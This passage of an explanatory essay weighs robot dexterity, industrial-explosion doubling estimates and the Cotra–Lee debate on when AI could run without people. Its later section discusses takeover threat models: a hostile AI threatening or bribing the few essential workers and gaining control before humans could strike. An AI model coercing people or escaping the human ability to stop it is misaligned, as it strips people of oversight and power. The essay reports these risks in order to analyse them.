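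Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks this is the main reason today's humanoids will not learn to use their hands well. In a 2025 essay he argued that developers are trying to teach dexterity largely from video, which leaves out what the hand feels. Speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning how to record sound and pictures, but nobody has a comparable way of recording touch.

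The hand itself is also hard to build. Fingers need many joints in a small space, with motors strong enough to open a jar, sensitive enough to hold an egg, and tough enough to survive years of knocks. Adding joints makes a hand more dexterous but also adds parts that can break. This is one reason many working robots have a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup instead.

### Batteries, wear and repair

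Limited battery life is fairly easy to work around in a factory. Atlas runs for up to four hours, then walks to a charging station and changes its own battery within three minutes, according to Money.bg. Changing batteries takes up a little over 1 percent of its time, provided the owner buys spares and keeps them charged. A robot that repairs roofs or clears forest paths would have more trouble, because it may be hours from the nearest charger.

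Wear is harder to avoid. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026) summarises a November 2026 article in which The Economist concluded that humanoids were not ready to replace workers on a large scale. The Economist cited unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high cost, with some models priced at up to $20,000. It also reported that about 60 percent of humanoids go to data collection, research and entertainment. This closely matches Counterpoint's figure and may well come from the same data, so it should not count as separate evidence.

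According to the article, the robot maker Reflex Robotics wants its joints to survive 20 million bends, though this is a goal and not a test result. An elbow that bent 20 times a minute for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under three years. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and if any one of them fails, the robot may have to stop.

For now, people repair the robots. The federation lists high maintenance costs among the main obstacles to wider use, and Counterpoint expects companies to set up platforms that manage and maintain leased robots. Leasing moves the risk of a breakdown from the customer to the owner, but someone still has to replace worn parts. IT之家 says that shops open around the clock expose faults that laboratory tests miss, so the pharmacies may soon provide better evidence on reliability than demonstrations have.

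### Safety around people

Factories have traditionally protected people from powerful robot arms with fences and with switches that cut the power when someone enters. Neither works well for a humanoid meant to share a room with people. A walking robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so cutting the power can make a heavy machine fall on whoever is next to it. Wheels reduce this danger, but they make stairs a problem.

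The federation says that humanoids still lack standardized safety rules. Shah mentions a humanoid that kicked a child in the stomach at an amusement park in China. One accident is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it helps explain why Goldberg expects physical therapy to be among the later uses. A patient who cannot step out of the way needs a robot that almost never makes a mistake, so 97 percent reliability would be far too low.

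### Can machines manage without good hands?

Goldberg argues that jobs "from agriculture to zookeeping" require reliable hands, and most of his colleagues seem to share his doubts. At a conference in China, roboticists debated whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80 percent of the 3,000 attendees rejected the idea, according to Nautilus, and the no side gained votes during the debate. When the interviewer asked whether the field might share a blind spot, Goldberg answered that these people work with robots and know their limitations.

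That makes them good judges of today's robots. It is less clear that they can predict what robots will do in 2050, because that depends on how capable AI becomes and how much it speeds up robotics. Lists of what robots cannot do also tend to go out of date quickly. Physical Intelligence's robots already fold laundry and make espresso, which both involve objects that are awkward to handle.

Binder replies that people have long done skilled work with remote manipulators and split hooks. This is strong evidence that a robot doesn't need a human-like hand with a human-like sense of touch, but weaker evidence that a robot without one could compete with a worker. Remote manipulators came into use in radioactive rooms and deep water because the alternative was to send a person in. It is acceptable there for a job to take several times as long, but it won't be to an employer who can hire someone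 with two good hands.

Binder also argues that companies can redesign factories so that the work requires less dexterity. Experience so far supports this, at least in part. The five million industrial robots in use succeed because engineers arranged the work around them, using clamps to hold parts in place and components shaped for a machine to pick up. Designers can also remove the need for dexterity by replacing a screw with a clip, or a loose cable with a rigid connector.

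So far, this has paid off mainly where a factory makes the same thing many thousands of times. Car plants have used robots for more than sixty years and still employ people to fit cables and trim. Binder could answer that engineers are expensive, and that AI able to do their work would make redesigning far smaller production lines worthwhile. That is plausible if AGI arrives, but someone would still have to build and install the new equipment.

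Redesign helps much less outside the factory. Plumbers work in old houses and nurses care for frail patients, and neither the houses nor the patients can be redesigned to suit a robot. Redesign also helps less with much repair work, because a broken machine is no longer in the state its designer planned. If Brooks and Goldberg are right about hands and Binder is right about factories, robots could take over much of manufacturing while people continued to repair the robots.

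## How fast could robots multiply once they build each other?

As long as people build and repair robots, a company that wants more of them needs more workers as well as more money. If robots could do that work, each batch could help build a larger one, and their number would grow like savings at compound interest. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how very capable AI could change the world.

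Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories that together could make everything they contain, including the robots. Some would make motors, some chips and some machine tools, so no single robot would have to copy itself. One humanoid robot could not build another from iron ore, just as one car worker could not build a car.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up AI research before it speeds up factories. Developers can copy software immediately, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. The computing power that a dollar buys also doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI software doubles in a year or less. For robot technology, they guess that a doubling takes one to four years.

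### People, then robots, then tiny machines

At first, in their account, AI would direct people. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each job and give advice along the way. It could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double output per worker.
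- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better planning might triple output again.
- Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the manual workforce.

Multiplying these factors gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to ten. Its forum summary says this tenfold increase could happen within a few years.

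The estimate is probably too high. The best firms may owe part of their lead to having the best workers, in which case the multiplication counts that advantage twice. Doubling the workforce also would not double output if the workers had to share the same machines. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for 60 percent of production, it would raise output by only about half. But even a threefold increase would be enormous, and it would need no new robots.

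As robots improved, they would take over more of the physical work, until they did all of it better than the best human workers. The size of the human workforce would then no longer limit output. The most useful measure would be how long the number of robots takes to double. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people building them.

Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to eventually produce tiny machines that assemble things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours. This is the most speculative part of the account, since nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

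### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots would double at first. Both assume today's machines and factories, along with AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate starts from what factories produce. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new factory equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. If it makes half as much, doubling takes two years. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so the doubling time is:

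5.4 ÷ 2.6 = about 2.1 years

(The note prints billions where it must mean trillions, but the ratio is the same.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth slightly. The calculation also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making the equipment. Robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for that cost. They also suppose that very capable AI could produce two to four times as much with the same equipment, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

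The estimate depends mostly on that last adjustment, for which there is no direct evidence because no such AI has ever run a factory. The estimate also covers only manufacturers' own equipment, but a larger manufacturing industry would need more mines, power stations and railways.

The other estimate starts from what a robot could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would put in three times the hours, and with expert direction it might do twice as much in each hour:

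$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

However, five months is too short for a doubling time because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year instead of ten, so the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it would rise fivefold, which a robot could cover with the $480,000 of work it would do in that time. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all.

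These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it because cheap AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot. This brings their estimate to about one year or less, but they give it less weight than the one based on factories.

The note's caution about this estimate is justified, because the estimate values a robot's work at today's wages. The first robots might well earn $240,000 a year, but a hundred million of them would compete with one another and drive wages down. The note also gives inconsistent figures for how long the number of robots would take to double, "on the order of a year" in the main text and a few years in an appendix. Two years has the best historical support because, according to the note, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about that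 fast with human workers.

### A calculation from the accounts of American industry

Binder includes the mines and power stations. He assumes AGI exists and can do physical work through robots, but allows no other new technology. To estimate how fast the whole system could grow, he uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, they give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

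The American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces things that have worn out, because there aren't enough workers to run many more factories. If factories could also build their own workers, far more of their output could go into growth.

To find the maximum rate, Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose that every industry grows at the same rate, so that none runs short of what another supplies, and that people consume nothing. Then for each product:

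yearly output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x is the list of every industry's output. For each unit of output, table A gives the materials used up, D gives the equipment worn out, and K gives the equipment needed. Solving the equation gives the growth rate g and the mix of industries x.

An economy with only one product shows how this works. Suppose that producing one unit a year uses up 0.5 units, including replacements for worn-out machines, and requires 0.7 units of equipment. That leaves 0.5 units for new equipment:

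g = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71, or 71 percent a year

This rate compounds continuously, because new machines start helping to build others as soon as they are ready. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, or 0.69 ÷ 0.71, about 0.97 years. If people consumed half of the surplus, 0.25 units would be left to invest, growth would fall to 36 percent a year, and doubling would take about 1.9 years. In Binder's full calculation, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

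The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of the industries and adds two more, one to make robots and one to run data centres. The table below converts its growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Costs included | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
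|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel at double the cost | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Goods for people to consume | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. A similar calculation for other rich countries, assuming free labour and today's working hours, gives an average of 1.3 years, and 1.8 for Germany, so the result is not peculiar to the United States.

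The number of robots could not double as quickly as a robot could pay for itself, because robots would also need buildings, machines and metal to work with. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour, around the clock, would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. But in the fastest-growing version of this economy, robots make up only 1.4 percent of output, compared with about 20 percent for construction and 17 percent for machinery.

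His magazine article therefore concludes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not slow growth significantly. In the technical version, however, the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times the computing.

The tables are also less detailed than they look. The figures for how much equipment each industry needs are averages for about 70 groups of industries, so they can hide an industry with unusually expensive equipment. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than either of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, because it counts the steel, power and buildings that the robots would need. But it only measures how fast such an economy could grow, not how soon anyone could build one.

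### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A billion robots would be enough to replace most human labour. Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so a billion could do the work of four billion people, roughly the whole human workforce.

Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far. Going from 100,000 to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, which takes 13.3 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 13.3 times is about 10,000. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

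| Number of robots | Doublings from 100,000 | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3 years | 7 years | 20 years |
| 100 million | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 60 years |
| 1 billion | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years | 80 years |

If the number of robots doubled every six years, the recent pace for robots of all kinds, today's schoolchildren could retire before it reached a billion. Yearly doubling would get there within the time a child spends in school. Half of those robots would appear in the final year, so a government that waited until robots were common would have little time to respond.

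Binder expects faster growth in the early years than the table shows, because the existing economy could build the first robots. A humanoid, like a car, needs metal, motors, batteries and electronics, which the economy already makes in huge quantities. Once AGI made robots profitable, investors could outbid other buyers for machinery, materials and construction crews.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change starting from today's American economy, with people's consumption held at its present level. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years. Starting from 100,000, that would be 7.6 doublings, or roughly one every six months. By the eighth year there are hundreds of millions of robots, but their number doubles only about once a year. Growth slows because the easy gains from redirecting existing industry have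 run out, and the economy has to build new mines, mills and power plants.

Redirecting what factories make would save far more time than scrapping or converting old buildings and machines, which Binder found would save a few months at most. People still need most of those buildings and machines, and many of the rest are houses, which are no use for making steel.

The amount of money invested matters fairly little. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income into automated production, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. The difference is only seven years because even a small automated sector that reinvests everything soon outgrows the money that started it.

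Some of this speed comes from assuming a perfect planner who knows in advance which industries to expand and never builds a factory in the wrong place. Real investors would make mistakes, and the first robot factories would probably have problems at first. But industry may already have shifted towards robots by the time AGI arrives, which would give the build-out a head start.

### Learning curves and the fastest possible growth

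These figures don't include the drop in cost that most products see as manufacturers gain experience. Economists describe this drop with a learning curve, which shows how far costs fall each time production doubles. If a robot takes half as much work to make, robots can multiply twice as fast.

Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable learning curve for robots, so they borrow from other industries. In the economy as a whole, production must double about three times to halve the cost. In chemicals it takes between one and ten doublings, and in computer chips only 0.2. For robots, they settle on a range of one to five doublings.

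Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The number of robots would grow from 100,000 to a billion in about 5.7 years, instead of the 13 it would take if every doubling took a year. That growth would take a little over eight years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and about two years if it halved after every one.

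The same arithmetic gives absurd results if it is extended far enough. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the number of robots becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation ends with the number of robots doubling in less than a second. A learning curve can describe the next few doublings, but some other constraint must eventually limit growth.

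One way to estimate the maximum speed at which robots could multiply is to look at animals, since an animal is a machine that moves, senses and copies itself. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days in good conditions, and rats in about six weeks. The comparison overstates how fast robots could multiply, because rats find their food ready-made, while robots would have to mine and smelt their materials.

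Energy sets a firmer limit, because no power system can double faster than it produces the energy to build another like itself. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar-powered electricity industry using today's technology would take about 1.6 years to recover everything that goes into it, and the economy as a whole would double in about 1.4 years.

Binder then designs a system for speed instead of long life. Its thin panels would last one year instead of 25, saving most of the material that protects ordinary panels from the weather. In about ten days, the system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to make its materials. After adding factories and transport delays, Binder puts the shortest doubling time at between about ten days and a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet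 makes on a large scale, and he concedes that robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to make quickly than power. Doubling in weeks is therefore a claim about what physics permits, and we can infer little from it about growth in the first decade.

Growth must eventually stop. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that Earth could support 100 trillion robots if they used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, at 100 watts each. Binder's robots use about 1,000 watts each, which would lower the limit to 10 trillion, still ten thousand times as many as it would take to replace the human workforce.

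### Building, power and minerals would delay growth

Most factories take one to two years to build, and their materials produce nothing during that time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that even if new buildings stood idle for an average of two years and new equipment for six months, the economy would still double in about a year and a half, compared with just under 11 months without delays. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish large projects in three to six months.

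Power is harder to expand, because electricity is already a large industry and generating more of it takes a lot of equipment. In the build-out model, power and other utilities take 2.4 years to double even with plants running around the clock, and about four to five years with realistic delays and investment. The next doubling takes roughly half as long.

The doubling time also depends on the energy source. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. If everything ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, the economy would take about 1.5 years to double, not counting construction delays. This is longer than the table of doubling times allows for, because the table assumes that mining and fuel costs only double. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for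 reliable power, so the true doubling time for solar is probably longer still. His article puts doubling times without fossil fuels "closer to two years than one".

Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy very much. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The ore mined in 1900 was about 2 percent copper, and today's is about 0.5 percent. In an economy ten times the present size, it might fall to 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. However, aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

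Computer chips could cause a longer delay than any of these. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is very complex and slow to expand. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that producers could make up for long waits by expanding sooner. He also admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a larger industry might contain a hidden bottleneck. Such hidden bottlenecks are a weakness of the method. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a table of industries can't show how quickly it could train its suppliers.

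### What could stop it

A shortage of people could stop the explosion if machines remained unable to do some essential jobs. Binder answers that if only one task in 20 still needed people, all workers could move to those tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that AI would have worked out how to automate the rest by then.

His answer works if people have to do only a small share of the work. If they had to do a quarter of it, output could grow only fourfold, or two doublings, before there were no more workers to add. If they had to do half, it could only double. He also assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs, which is easier for packing boxes than for repairing high-voltage equipment. Robots' difficulty with handwork and repairs is therefore the most serious practical objection to the explosion. If it persists, robots could still make a great many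 goods, but the number of robots would soon depend on the number of human mechanics.

Lack of demand might also limit growth. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there would probably be enough demand for at least the first few doublings. After that, growth would depend on what the owners of the factories wanted, and rival states might want weapons long after consumers had enough cars. Governments could also forbid robot factories, although Binder doubts that every country would.

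The calculation depends above all on having AI that can do the work. Binder starts counting once researchers have developed that AI, at a computing cost similar to that of a human brain, and the robots it controls. Writing as djbinder, he accepts that growth could be much slower if the computing cost a thousand times more, though he does not expect costs to stay that high for long. The explosion would start twenty years later if AGI arrived in 2050 instead of 2030, and would never start if no AI learned to do most physical work.

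Grilo writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

Some people doubt that economic growth would explode even if AI could do most jobs. In *The Great Inflection?*, an older debate in Asterisk, one side gave a 65 percent chance that automating most human tasks would bring at least a decade of growth far above the past century's average, while the other gave 10 to 20 percent. They were debating growth in the economy's total value, which could rise much more slowly than the number of machines. If robots made cars almost free, making a thousand times as many might add little to national income, even though the robots and their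 factories would still exist.

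## When could machines keep going without people?

However many robots there were, they would still depend on people if a single essential job, such as mending power lines, needed human hands. In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes treating the end of that dependence as a milestone. Cotra counts an AI population as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had.

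Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because people use the term AGI so loosely that some already apply it to existing systems. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, noting that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument was worth having. This milestone leaves less room for such disputes, because nobody would claim that the model could run a quartz mine.

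To survive and grow without people, machines would have to do at least the following:

- generate electricity, and maintain the power plants and lines that supply it
- mine quartz, metals and fuel, and find substitutes when deposits run low
- turn quartz into silicon wafers, and wafers into chips
- move materials between mines, factories and data centres
- repair and eventually replace everything that wears out, including the robots themselves

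At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Those gains would run out, and further growth would take more land, metal and power. Over longer periods the machines would also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and with solar storms that can knock out a power grid.

Being able to do people's work would not be enough for machines to keep going without them. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them, and those people were suddenly gone, the machines might not be able to build the robots they needed before the electricity failed. Cotra allows that they might find a creative way around this.

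Until machines are self-sufficient, they will eventually stop if people stop working, so people who wanted to reverse a bad arrangement could go on strike. After that point, a strike would no longer stop the machines. Even an earlier strike would hurt the strikers too, since hospitals and water pumps use the same electricity as the machines.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, much as Čapek's Robots did. That would deter only an AI that cared about its own survival, and it would not prevent an accident or stop a person from using AI to make a plague. Cotra also warns that AI systems could take control while they still relied on people for physical work, so she thinks waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions would be a mistake.

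### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. They set out their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by Asterisk. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

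So Cotra gives this at least five times the probability that Lee does, over a period half as long. Neither derived these numbers from a model. Lee bases his on years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, from which he concluded that anything physical takes longer than people expect. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent while companies automate physical work.

### Brains or bodies

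Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, robots, including many that already exist, could become useful soon after better software appears.

Lee wouldn't be surprised if good enough robot brains arrived within ten years, but he thinks the bodies would not be ready. Like Rodney Brooks, he thinks robots' hands fall well short of people's. He compares robots to aircraft, which outdo birds in some ways, although nobody can build a machine that both flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A steel finger also doesn't heal from a cut as a human finger does. Matching the human body might take a different kind of technology.

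Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that a robot hand might solve the problem of touch by combining pressure sensors with infrared. Self-driving cars similarly make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

The shirt-folding trial is a little evidence for Lee's view, because people steering the robot's arms did hardly any better than the AI model. But the trial covered only one kind of arm and one kind of task, so it can't settle the question.

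Lee's case also depends less on the quality of robots' hands than it first appears. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

### Making enough robots and keeping them running

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to build 100 million to a billion affordable robots, even starting from a working prototype as capable as a person. Reaching 100 million from today's numbers in that time would mean doubling every one to two years, which is close to the estimates of people who expect an industrial explosion. Lee also agrees with Cotra that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. Here they differ mainly on whether the robots now being sold are good enough to count as the start of that process.

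They disagree more about repair. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs mending after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch across the campus at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to become reliable, that people still had to maintain them, and that the business made too little profit.

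Low profits would not trouble machines in a world without people, but unreliable robots would. If robots did all the repairs, the share of their working time that went on repairs would be:

share spent on repairs = hours of work per repair ÷ hours a robot works between breakdowns

Suppose a robot breaks down after a week of continuous work, or 168 hours. If repairing it takes 17 hours of robot labour, including making the spare part, repairs use about a tenth of the robots' work. If repairing it takes 168 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. If it takes longer, robots break down faster than the others can repair them, so their number shrinks however many there were at the start. A robot can therefore be cheap enough for a company with human mechanics but still be unable to sustain a population of machines without people.

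### What chip workers know

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

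If Lee is right, general intelligence would not quickly make up for the missing knowledge. The survivors in his example would have billions of human brains, working hands and every manual.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI may also become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

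Lee doubts that the first answer gives companies enough reason to automate. Automating a chip factory would save wages, but it might not make the factory much faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Collier adds that the United States lacks workers with the right training. Lee accepts that new factories would be profitable, but he suspects the obstacle to building them is expertise that is hard to write down. If so, the knowledge companies most want to automate is also the hardest to capture. He admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

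Trial and error would also be slow in a chip factory. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get about four rounds of learning a year, though it could test many variations in each. But it might have years to learn, because existing chips would keep working for a while. Electricity would be more urgent, because a power grid can fail within days. If people disappeared, the AI would probably need the know-how of line workers and plant operators before that of chip engineers.

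Collier raised the related problem that chip-making depends on thousands of suppliers, and many of their jobs may be too small or obscure to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs together. Programmers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, from one broad body of training data. Whether robots will learn physical work the same way depends on the data gap described earlier. Cotra considers new efforts to train robots by imitation and reinforcement a promising start.

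### The last worker at the mine

Many essential jobs are also scattered across the world. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at each place and still need someone nearby for the rest, so an economy that needs a metal from a mine in Chile would also need someone in Chile.

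Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running, but she thinks that millions of robots and only a few thousand people might eventually be enough to do this. These people would not need special training, because an AI could watch through cameras on their heads and give them instructions through earpieces. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing workers in much the same way, but with a far larger workforce.

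Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people would refuse to put up with it. But he thinks a few thousand workers would be far too few, and his guesses during the debate ranged from millions to hundreds of millions.

When work is spread across many sites, it is hard to reduce the number of people needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the machines depend on 50,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories, and each needs one person on hand day and night. If four people share the shifts at each site, the machines need 200,000 workers, even if everyone spends most of the day waiting. Sending workers from site to site would lower that number, but only for jobs that could wait until they arrived.

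The number of people the machines still need affects how long people could reverse the change. A strike by ten million essential workers would be hard to break. If only a thousand were essential, a hostile AI could keep going by threatening or bribing enough of them, which is why Cotra thinks the difference between a million people and a thousand matters so much. A thousand people might also find it easier to organise, but the system that directed their work would be watching them. People could therefore lose most of their power to stop the machines well before the machines could do without them.

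### A route that skips robots

Cotra thinks machines might become self-sufficient without good humanoid robots. Highly intelligent AI could direct laboratory research that leads to microscopic, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Hands, elbow joints and mechanics would then hardly matter. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades to develop.

There is little evidence to judge this route by. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how difficult particular inventions would be. It criticises Cotra's prediction that a fast-growing AI civilisation would probably develop technology such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating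 the number of AI workers and their equipment, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. The only public example it could think of was Binder's design for fast-growing solar power.

Cotra is right that nobody can show the probability is very low. But nobody has even a rough estimate of how difficult this route would be, so it is the weakest support for a ten-year forecast.

### Evidence that would change their minds

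Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids factories are making. She also asks whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. The answer would show whether the obstacle is know-how or cost. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole industry behind AI, counting the people, machines and power plants it needs, and repeat the count over time.

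Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. If their numbers rose very quickly, he would take it as a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, which by that standard counts somewhat in Cotra's favour. But Lee is also looking for robots that employers can put straight into human jobs, and there are still very few of those.

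Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions if specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids did not. Cotra would see progress, because fewer people would be doing the work. Lee would conclude that people were still hard to replace, because the robots would be bolted to the floor and people would be bringing them parts.

Nobody can test machines' self-sufficiency directly without removing all the people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining human workers are essential. Running a mine or power station for a year with no one on site or on call would be a safe but partial test.

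### What other forecasts predict

Most forecasts about robots or AGI concern something easier than self-sufficiency, so their dates can't be compared directly with forecasts of self-sufficiency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that by April 2028 two-legged robots would "begin to do useful work in the real world" alongside human tradespeople, UnHerd reported. His prediction could come true on time even if all of Lee's claims are correct.

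Bank of America predicts that a billion humanoid robots will be at work by 2050, according to OODA Loop's *Why the humanoid workforce is running late*, and Morgan Stanley has published a similar figure. The same article reports that the roboticist Daniela Rus said in a Boston talk that large fleets of humanoids are not yet useful in factories and warehouses. Even a billion robots might all need human mechanics, as a billion cars do now.

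David Reger, head of the German company Neura Robotics, has given the boldest date. In August 2026 he said that robots would take over every physical task within two to five years, as Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* reported. Reger sells robots, and his company has orders worth over €1.5 billion and wants about €30 billion in revenue by 2030, according to TecnoAndroid's *Neura Robotics* (2026). He says that the time needed to train its robots fell from 60 hours to 14 in three months. But he also says that robots still lack reflexes and that there is no equivalent of the internet for the physical data they need to learn from. It is hard to see how a company could solve both problems, and then build enough robots for every physical task on Earth, in five years.

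The conference vote described earlier suggests that roboticists are much more doubtful, but it is hard to interpret because accounts of it differ. Robohub's *What’s coming up at IROS2025* (2025) gives the motion as "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers", without a date, while later accounts mention 2050. Nautilus reported that 80 percent voted against it, and Galileo's *I robot umanoidi non ci possono rubare, ancora, il lavoro* puts the share at around 90 percent.

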